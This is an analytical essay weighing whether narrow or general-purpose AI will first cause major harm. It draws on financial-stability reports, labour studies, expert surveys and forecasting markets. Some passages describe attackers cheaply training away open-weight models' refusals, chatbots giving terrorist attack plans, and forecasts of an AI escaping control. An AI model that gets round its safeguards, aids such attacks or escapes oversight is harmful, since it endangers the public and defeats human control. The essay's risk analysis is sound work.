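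They also point out that AI has few crises to learn from. A typical rich country has a systemic financial crisis only once in about 43 years, and the causes differ each time. A model that has performed well for a decade may never have been tested in the conditions where its mistakes would matter most.

Fast panics don't require AI, however. On 9 March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion after investors warned one another by phone and online. So even if AI programs take part in a future bank run, it might still have happened without them.

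One reply to the monoculture argument is that exchanges can stop the selling. American exchanges halt all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, halt again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. They used the 7% halt four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread through the United States. A pause should work well against an error like the one in the Flash Crash, because it gives people time to notice that nothing has happened to justify the prices.

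Circuit breakers have weaknesses too. In January 2016 China introduced one that closed its market after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in four days, partly because investors hurried to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities then dropped it. If investors have good reason to think shares are worth less, a pause only delays the fall. Exchanges also can't halt withdrawals from a bank or sales of loans traded elsewhere.

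Critics also argue that investors differ. A pension fund that plans to hold shares for 30 years has no reason to copy a program that trades every second, and it may buy when the program sells. In August 2007, several American funds that traded by computer lost heavily within days, apparently because one had to sell shares that the others also owned. The wider market barely moved, and many of those shares soon recovered. The episode supports Gensler and Bailey on the danger of similar strategies, but it also supports their critics, since investors with different strategies limited the damage.

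The evidence on newer models is mixed. In 2025 the Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee had language models play a trading game that researchers had earlier used to study herding among finance professionals. The models herded less often than people had, although instructions to maximise profit could make them herd when it was profitable. The Bank of England is running simulations with foreign partners to learn when AI trading agents would behave alike. One possible remedy is to give the agents objectives that take public policy into account, according to The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов*.

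Financial firms may also share weaknesses without trading in the same way, a risk Weistroffer (2026) examined for the ECB in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry*. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026) reports the ECB's finding that a common technology can expose banks and asset managers to the same risks, even when one firm uses it to score borrowers and another to manage investments. A fault or cyberattack at one supplier could then disrupt many firms on the same day.

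A monoculture of trading programs would count as narrow AI if each firm had built or bought a model only for trading, but that assumption is becoming less safe. Firms that train their own narrow models may end up with different ones, whereas only a few companies make the leading general-purpose models. If funds begin to rely on those companies' agents, the monoculture argument will instead support the view that general-purpose AI will do major harm first.

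### How companies borrow for AI

The official warnings of 2026 are mostly about how AI is financed. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, used to pay for them out of profits, but in 2026 most of them invested more in AI than their operations generated in cash. Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*, which summarises the ECB's November review, reports that hyperscalers had sold more than $200 billion of bonds in the US market alone that year. Morgan Stanley estimates global AI-related debt issuance at about $450 billion, roughly double the 2025 level, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Debt, Iran Conflict Can Deepen Financial Market Risks, BoE Warns*.

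Some of the borrowing doesn't appear among the companies' own debts. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, calls this "shadow borrowing". Investors set up a separate company to build a data centre, and that company borrows from private credit funds and other institutions. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and may guarantee some of the payments. The hyperscaler's rent pays the interest, but on paper, most of the debt belongs to the separate company. The business school IESE gives the example of Meta's $27 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl for a data centre campus in Louisiana.

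Estimates of these hidden obligations vary widely. IESE counts roughly $65 billion of financing outside the hyperscalers' balance sheets, while the ECB estimates that their off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion in mid-2026. The ECB's total probably covers far more than loans, including promises to rent buildings and buy equipment in later years. A 15-year lease can get a company into trouble much as a loan can, but the $4 trillion is not an estimate of likely losses.

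The debts also last longer than much of what they pay for, since a bond may run for decades while advanced chips lose their value in a few years. Chip makers also often finance their customers' purchases, so their own money funds some of their sales. Vujčić warns in the foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that this circular financing makes the underlying demand hard to gauge. Reporter.gr's *Τράπεζα της Αγγλίας* reports the Bank of England's analysis that it also makes investors more likely to lower their expectations for many companies at once.

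### Stress tests of a fall in AI shares

In July 2026 the Bank of England examined what would happen if investors lost faith in AI companies' future profits. In its scenario, share prices fall sharply, particularly in the United States, and the damage reduces British output by 2.2 percentage points. LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026) presents that figure as the maximum reduction. About 36% of the effect comes from share prices and almost half from trouble in bond markets, where companies would have to pay more to borrow.

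Britain produces a little more than £3 trillion a year, so a loss of 2.2% would be close to £70 billion, or about $90 billion. Lost output in Britain alone would almost reach the upper line, and losses in the United States, which is much more exposed, would surely take the total past it. No other test of economic harm from AI in 2026 so clearly implies a loss of that size. But the fall in share prices is an assumption, and the calculation doesn't show how likely it is.

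Several things make a large fall in share prices plausible. AI companies account for about half the value of the S&P 500, compared with a quarter in 2022. The July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes a significant rise in hedge funds' borrowing to buy shares. Funds that have borrowed may have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further. Small investors have also put money into funds that use borrowing to magnify gains and losses. The ECB expects American companies to raise about $212 billion by listing their shares in 2026, compared with $44 billion in 2025, and waves of listings have often come near a market's peak. The ECB has also cited one American hedge fund as a warning about borrowing to invest in AI. TechCentral.ie's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* says the fund collapsed, although other accounts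 say it only came close.

There is also good evidence that the financial system could absorb a fall. The ECB simulated a severe shock to private credit (loans that investment funds make directly to companies) and a sell-off in shares and risky bonds. Direct losses for euro area institutions were limited, although insurers and pension funds lost more as the prices of their other investments fell, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. Euro area banks had promised only €24.3 billion to 165 large companies that supply the AI industry, and the companies had not yet drawn €11 billion of it (UA.News' *ECB warns of AI borrowing and public debt risks in euro area* relays the figures).

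Real markets went through a milder test during 2026. The Bank of England's November report said that investors' expectations of AI companies' earnings had swung repeatedly, with some amplification within markets. But spillovers between markets had been limited, and the British financial system had held up. The Bank was more worried about AI financing, which it called "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought increasingly likely to spread stress between parts of the system.

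The ECB compares AI's rapid shift to borrowing with both the dotcom boom and the American mortgage boom, but does not call AI a bubble. When technology shares collapsed after March 2000, the Nasdaq lost more than three quarters of its value, but the American recession was short and mild because most of the losses fell on shareholders. The mortgage losses of 2008, by contrast, fell on banks and other lenders and led to a worldwide recession. In 2026 AI finance still looked more like the dotcom boom, but each year of heavy borrowing brings it closer to the mortgage boom.

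### Whether a burst bubble is harm from AI

If the Bank of England's scenario came true, the simplest argument for calling it a harm from AI would be the comparison with *H*₀. Without AI, there would have been no boom in AI shares, no rush to build data centres and so no collapse. Taken literally, the test would make AI the decisive cause. The OECD's incident monitor already classifies events broadly. It logged the Bank's July warning as an AI event, although its summary, OECD's *Bank of England Warns of Financial Stability Risks* (2026), notes that no harm had yet occurred.

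If this argument is right, general-purpose AI is to blame. Investors are lending hundreds of billions of dollars for systems that they hope will do a large share of all office work, not for better protein models or software that ranks posts. The highest valuations make most sense if something close to AGI arrives soon.

The argument against counting a crash in AI investment as harm caused by AI is that no AI system would have done the damage. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, but few people would list those losses with deaths in railway accidents. A mistaken belief about profits ruined the investors, and a mistaken belief about canals or tulips could have done the same. Likewise, if the leading models in the 2026 boom were a fraud that investors had believed in just as firmly, the crash would be no smaller.

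Share prices would probably fall furthest if investors decided that AGI was not coming. Counting the crash as the first major harm to society would then mean blaming AGI for it, even though AGI did not exist. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, raised a less extreme possibility in November, when he said that AI's benefits might arrive later than markets expect. LBC reported that he remained optimistic about AI itself.

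The case against attributing a burst bubble to AI seems stronger. For the comparison with *H*₀, we should consider what would have happened if people had built and believed in the same companies but the systems had not acted as they did. By that standard, neither narrow AI nor general AI would have caused the crash. The crash would be evidence about investors more than about AI systems, but it would still be a disaster, and a finance ministry should prepare for it as carefully as for any other.

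A financial loss should count when AI systems' abilities cause it. Early in 2026, fear that AI would undermine software companies contributed to a sell-off in their shares. If those companies later lost their customers to general-purpose models and couldn't repay their loans, the models' abilities would have caused the defaults. But society would lose less than the lenders, because the customers would have switched to something cheaper or better.

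### Lost jobs and lost spending

The most detailed public account of how job losses could lead to a crash is a fictional memo dated June 2028, which the investment research firm Citrini Research published in February 2026. In the memo, companies replace office workers with AI agents, and the workers spend less. Other companies then lose sales and cut costs by buying more AI. Well-paid people fall behind on their mortgages, unemployment passes 10%, and shares lose 38% of their value. The memo alarmed investors, and press reports partly blamed it for a fall in several software and payments shares.

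Each step of that story is possible, but the size of the effect depends on what happens to the money that workers no longer earn. The United States has about 160 million workers. If 1% of them lost jobs that paid $65,000 a year, they would lose about $104 billion a year in wages. Their employers would still have that money, and could keep it as profit, pay it to an AI company or charge customers less. If the lost wages are *W*, the workers would have spent a share $c_w$ of them and the new recipients spend a share $c_r$, total spending changes at first by

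$$\Delta C = W\,(c_r - c_w)$$

If the workers would have spent 90% of the money and the recipients spend 40%, both invented figures, spending falls by $52 billion. That would hurt, but it is small for an economy of about $30 trillion. American employers also lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month, and most find other work. A crisis would require job losses many times larger, or so fast that people could not find new jobs.

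Researchers who study employment disagree about whether the losses have begun. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company. In the first version of their study, in August 2025, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. There was no such fall among older workers in the same occupations. They compared people within the same firms, so the gap is less likely to reflect only a bad year for technology companies.

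Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 people in Denmark, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. In the first version of their paper, in 2025, they found almost no effect on either and could rule out an average effect of more than 1%. The two studies may both be right, because the Danish data ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much office work, an average over all ages could hide losses among the young, and Denmark's labour market differs from America's.

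In March 2026, Anthropic economists Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory reported no systematic rise in unemployment since late 2022 among the American workers most exposed to AI. They measured exposure partly by what people used Claude for. They also found signs that young people were having more trouble entering the most exposed occupations, but the result was barely statistically significant. Anthropic has an interest in how people see this question, although its usage data are hard to get elsewhere.

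Higher interest rates are the main rival explanation for young people's difficulties. Rates rose sharply in 2022, as technology companies were finding they had hired too many people during the pandemic, and firms that need to save money often stop hiring beginners first. Companies may also prefer to tell shareholders that they are replacing staff with AI when they are really cutting jobs because of weak sales.

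Even so, the lost wages could already be large. If about 2.5 million young Americans would otherwise work in the most exposed occupations, a 13% gap means 325,000 missing jobs, or nearly $15 billion a year in wages at $45,000 each. The number of workers and the salary are guesses, and many of these people will have found other jobs. The total is still about 15 times the dollar figure in the lower line, and the only reasons not to count it are that no single event caused it and that employers or customers may have gained what the workers lost. If AI did cause the gap, general-purpose models caused most of it, since writing code and answering customers are among the most common uses of chatbots.

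Governments could also prevent lost jobs from leading to lost spending. In March and April 2020, American employers cut about 22 million jobs, far more and far faster than in any forecast for AI. Congress sent out cheques and raised unemployment benefits, and households' total after-tax income rose that year. The response was expensive, but the shutdown was expected to be temporary. If AI replaced workers permanently, the payments would have to continue for years, which a government already paying high interest on its debt might find hard to promise.

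## Expert surveys and forecasts

Nobody has measured how often each kind of AI does major harm, so some researchers have asked AI specialists, forecasters with good records on other subjects, and users of public prediction websites to estimate it. Hardly any of their questions distinguish narrow from general systems. But a few answers imply a yearly rate of major harm from general-purpose AI, and others give a date for AGI, which determines how long AI short of AGI has to do major harm first.

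### What 272 AI experts expect by 2030

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, the source of the upper line, ran in three rounds between September and November 2025 and appeared in June 2026. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed every round. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and again assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

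If practice doesn't change, the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030 is above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if practice doesn't change (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
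| Power centralization | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

The intervals understate the experts' uncertainty. They show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar people, but individual experts disagreed sharply about how likely a catastrophe was. Experts also rated only the risks they claimed to know about, and the number of specialists per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. People who specialise in a danger probably take it more seriously than most, so the sample may lean towards worry. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their experts had no record of accurate forecasting.

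### Why the percentages can't be added

The five percentages in the table add up to 89.9%, and all 18 that exceed 10% add up to more than 200%, which can't be the probability of anything. Adding probabilities works only when no two of the events can happen together. If $p_i$ is the chance of catastrophe from risk *i*, all we can conclude without further information is that

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(\text{at least one}) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i p_i\Big)$$

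For the five risks in the table, the chance of at least one catastrophe is anywhere from 21.5% to 89.9%. The 18 risks aren't independent. Suppose a company racing its rivals releases a model too early, no regulator stops it, and a terrorist uses it to make a virus. That one epidemic could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. If the risks were independent and each had a chance of only 10%, at least one catastrophe would be 85% likely. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the separate figures.

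### How the money threshold may raise the figures

A financial loss of $100 billion was enough for a harm to count as catastrophic, even if nobody died. The study's severity scale labels a loss of that size "economic collapse", although it is only about 0.1% of what the world produces in a year. Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks already do more than $10 billion of damage every year.

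The scale also doesn't require a single event. One participant thought that even with pragmatic efforts, it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. An expert could reasonably call the five-year total of $100 billion catastrophic. The same participant expected at least 100 deaths over that period despite such efforts, which is far fewer than a million.

The ratings for environmental harm also suggest that deaths aren't behind all the high figures. Experts put its chance of catastrophe at 12% with pragmatic efforts, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks. It is hard to see how data centres' use of electricity and materials could kill a million people by 2030, but easier to imagine it causing $100 billion of damage. Financial damage may not explain the rating, though, because the scale covers ten areas of harm and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which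 one each expert had in mind. An expert could also have been thinking of the collapse of an ecosystem or, for other risks, a total surveillance state. The figures are therefore a poor guide to the chance of a war or pandemic that kills a million people.

### Whether the experts meant narrow or general AI

The study does not specify a kind of AI for any of its 24 risks. It comes closest in its ratings of who is responsible for dealing with each risk, which separate developers of general-purpose models from developers of specialised systems. On a scale from 1 to 5, general-purpose developers received a median of 4 or 5 for nearly every risk, and Saeri and colleagues describe these developers' responsibility as the highest.

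This suggests that the experts mostly had general-purpose AI in mind, but the study's definition of responsibility covers more than causing harm. It combines how much a group contributes to the harm with whether it ought to act and whether it has the skill and money to do so. A rich company could therefore score highly for a harm that somebody else's product causes. One participant also pointed out that specialised developers often inherit decisions from the platforms they build on, so an expert might blame the platform's owner for harm caused by a narrow product.

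The wording of the risks is better evidence of which kind of AI each one involves. The "dangerous capabilities" category includes deception, political strategy, AI development and self-replication, and few narrow systems could do even two of these. The "weapons and cyberattacks" category covers both a state's autonomous weapons and a lone attacker using an ordinary chatbot, so its 21% could come from either kind of AI.

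### Much lower forecasts for much larger harms

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced far lower estimates. It brought together 169 people between June and October 2022, some of them specialists in the risks and the rest "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate near-term predictions. Participants explained their forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates of the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2030 range from 0.01% to 0.35% in such tournaments.

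In the tournament, a catastrophe meant about 800 million deaths, not one million. If every tenfold increase in deaths made a disaster about a quarter as likely, that would account for the gap between 21.5% and 0.35%. That rate of decline isn't absurd, so the experts in the two studies may not disagree much. To get down to 0.01%, each tenfold increase would have to make a disaster about one fourteenth as likely. The date of the tournament also matters, because it ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

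The tournament's figures are much higher over a longer period. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median specialist saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a 9% chance. Both groups thought biological risks were less likely to cause a catastrophe than AI or nuclear weapons, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. Karger (2023) reports in *Forecasting existential risks* that months of argument did little to bring participants closer to agreement. A single average from any panel deserves limited trust if people still disagree this much after reading one another's best arguments.

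### Language models and the risk of an epidemic

A more useful forecast concerns one kind of AI and one kind of harm. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters how language models would affect the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median specialist put the chance at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming a language model could match the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

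These figures give a rough rate for general-purpose AI. If the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is entirely due to language models, they would be a decisive cause of four in five such epidemics. But specialists who imagine a model that good may also imagine other advances, such as better laboratory robots or specialised design tools, so some of the rise may be due to narrow AI. The study didn't ask a matching question about those tools.

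Most participants expected models to reach that score after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned another panel of 77 forecasters around the time of the Active Site trial, well after o3's result. Their median forecast for a similar outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%, below the 1.5% a year that the first panel's answers might imply now that a model has reached the score. The median fell to 0.2% among those who answered again after learning how little the chatbots had helped novices. The two panels had different members, but the figures suggest that specialists more readily call a future test score alarming than change their forecast once a model achieves it.

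A yearly risk of 1.5% adds up to about 7% over five years, and a yearly risk of 0.2% adds up to 1%. Participants also thought precautions would remove most of the extra risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus, the median specialist expected a yearly risk of 1.25%, but only 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from bypassing safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen their customers and orders.

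### Which model terrorists would use

The Belfer Center's pre-mortem makes the most specific forecast about the source of a first disaster. Stephen Casper told the Harvard Gazette that a very large AI-enabled terrorist attack would probably involve either a closed model with poor safeguards or an open-weight model. A model's weights are the numbers set during training. The developer of a closed model keeps them private, so everyone else has to use the model through the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it in private.

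The developer of a closed model can remove dangerous research from its training data, train it to refuse harmful requests, check conversations for misuse and ban suspicious users. Casper thinks these measures work well in combination, so he expects attackers to use models that lack them. With an open-weight model, an attacker can train away its refusals for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, or download a version that someone else has altered. Casper says there are about 15,000 such versions on Hugging Face. Open models are only about six months behind the best closed ones, so he expected one to match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas 2026. He sees credible risks of a major attack "within months, or a year or two, if not now".

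The reasoning is sound, but the forecast would be hard to prove wrong. If a closed model helped terrorists kill 50 people, most observers would decide afterwards that its safeguards had been poor. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave American government investigators viable plans for terrorist attacks in 2026. Nearly every closed model might therefore count as poorly safeguarded. The forecast also doesn't compare general-purpose models with narrow ones, because it assumes that the attackers will use a leading general-purpose model or an open equivalent.

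Some evidence supports that assumption. The same article describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, who said the group had used leading chatbots to make bombs deadlier, operate captured weapons and study failed attacks. None of the known cases has yet been the kind of mass-casualty attack that specialists fear. Boko Haram killed many people long before it had chatbots, so if a future attack kills 50, AI may be only a contributing cause.

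These uses support the argument in Breaking Defense (2026) that AI companies should worry about conventional attacks as much as about chemical, biological and nuclear ones. *Will generative AI fundamentally change terrorist threats*, however, argues that many feared threats are still hypothetical and that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones. That preference gives more reason to doubt that terrorists will use specialised biology models than that they will use chatbots, which are cheap and need no special training.

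### Predictions of a first AI disaster

Forecasting websites come closest to asking about a first major harm. Manifold users bet play money on future events, while Metaculus users submit probabilities, which the site combines. The forecasts below date from late 2024 to October 2025, before the Minab strike and the cyberattacks of 2026.

| Website | Event | Deadline | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from an AI's own actions | End of 2026 | 25% |
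| Manifold | The same | End of 2030 | 71% |
| Metaculus | 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from an AI malfunction | Before 2032 | 75% |
| Metaculus | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage from an AI malfunction | Before 2032 | 25% |
| Manifold | 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage from AI, including misuse | Before 2030 | 32% |

Forecasts for small disasters are high, considering how much the questions exclude. Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* had 135 forecasters, and its rules exclude any disaster that a person ordered the AI to cause. Only 36 people had answered the version about larger disasters. The last row, which almost exactly matches the upper line, comes from *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of such questions on the forum LessWrong. The comparison suggests that this forecast is so high because misuse and purely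 economic damage both count.

Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* comes closest to separating narrow from general AI, because it requires the AI to be "sufficiently advanced" and excludes simple models built for a narrow purpose. It also excludes brief market crashes like the one in 2010. The harm must be one that would not have happened without the AI, so the market roughly forecasts when general-purpose AI will be a decisive cause of $1b in losses.

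The question has a separate forecast for each year, so we can calculate a hazard rate. In October 2025, traders put the chance of an incident at 8% by the end of 2025 and 25% by the end of 2026. If no incident happened in 2025, the chance of one in 2026 was (25 − 8) / (100 − 8), or about 18%. The same calculation gives 27% for 2027 and between 16% and 24% for each year from 2028 to 2030. The traders apparently didn't expect the danger to double every year. We could use their rates directly to estimate whether narrow or general AI will cause major harm first, but no website has a matching question for narrow AI.

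The Binance theft would probably not count, because people directed it and the AI was only one of their tools. It is also unclear whether the Minab strike would count. In May 2026, Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* gave a 25% chance that an AI would escape control and cause more than $100 million in damage that year, but few people had traded on it.

Forecasts from such small groups can also be inconsistent. At one point Manifold gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, and a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. The first probability can't be higher than the second, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills at least 1,000.

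How a group combines its answers can affect the result as much as who is in the group. Six members of Samotsvety (2024), a team of experienced forecasters, estimated the chance of an AI calamity at 10%, 1%, 40%, 16%, 2% and 35%. The team combined these into a figure of 9.7% using a geometric average, which gives less weight to a few high answers. An ordinary average would be 17%. The Delphi study used ordinary averages, so a minority of very worried experts could have raised its figures considerably.

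One of the Samotsvety forecasters started with a 40% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years and a 70% chance that it would then cause a million deaths. Forecasting harm this way requires first estimating when advanced AI will arrive.

### When AGI will arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel of AI experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert's date for AGI was 2050, and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The survey's definition of AGI is demanding, requiring it to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist thought 80% likely. Allowing for the other 20%, the year by which AGI is more likely than not to exist would be later than 2050.

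Metaculus users expect it much sooner. In late July 2026, their median date was October 2032 for the "first general AI system" (roughly 1,900 forecasters) and August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which has to pass an easier set of tests (roughly 1,800 forecasters). A system could pass Metaculus' tests years before it outperformed the best lawyers, accountants and engineers, so these users aren't necessarily more optimistic about the technology than the institute's panel.

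The AI Futures Project pays more attention to how fast AI is improving. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimated that the length of the tasks leading models can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. In March 2026, METR measured this length at 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview. If the doubling continued at that rate, models would be able to complete tasks that take a working year, about 2,000 hours, in the second half of 2028. That wouldn't be enough to establish AGI, because METR tests mostly software tasks and considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. But it shows how someone who trusts the trend can expect AGI decades before the institute's panel does.

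The later AGI arrives, the more time narrow and general-purpose systems have to cause major harm first. The table shows how much the arrival date matters, counting from the end of 2026. It uses the same invented rates as the earlier race, 2% and 20% a year, but applies them to both kinds of system combined.

| If AGI arrives in | Years left | Harm before AGI at 2% a year | Harm before AGI at 20% a year |
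|---|---|---|---|
| August 2028 | 1.6 | 3% | 28% |
| October 2032 | 5.8 | 11% | 69% |
| Early 2050 | 23 | 37% | 99% |

People who expect AGI in 2050 should therefore be fairly confident that something other than AGI will cause the first harm above the lower threshold, unless they think such harms are very rare. It might not be narrow AI, because general-purpose models short of AGI could also cause such a harm in the 23 years before 2050.

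Forecasters also expect AGI to be more dangerous if it arrives early. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* reports that Metaculus users put the existential risk at 50% if a general AI system arrived between 2025 and 2030, compared with 12% if it arrived between 2040 and 2060. If they are right, an early AGI would leave other systems less time to do harm first and would be more likely to do harm soon after it arrived.

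### How accurate the forecasters have been

The 2022 tournament offers the best test so far, because the outcomes of 38 of its 172 questions are known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that participants badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7% and specialists 24.6%.

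The specialists did better on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. This lends some support to people who predict when AGI will arrive by extending a trend, although the rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or things that change slowly. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

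The most accurate forecasters disagree about the long-term danger, so we can't settle the question by listening to them. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of long-term risk. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance, and specialists gave it 9%.

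Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Before the Active Site trial, the median superforecaster predicted that 16% of novices with language models would finish the core tasks, and the median virologist predicted 40%. In the trial, 5.2% did. The virologists made the worst predictions even though they knew the most about laboratory work. The tournament's participants were also too optimistic about green technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, when it actually cost $7.50.

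Forecasters may therefore underestimate how soon AI will achieve high test scores and overestimate how soon this will change what people can do in the physical world. The evidence for the second error is thin, since it comes from one trial and a few questions about energy. If forecasters are making both errors, AGI that meets a test-based definition will arrive earlier than the panels expect, while epidemics and other harms that require physical work will come later. Both errors would make narrow AI less likely to do major harm first than the published forecasts imply.
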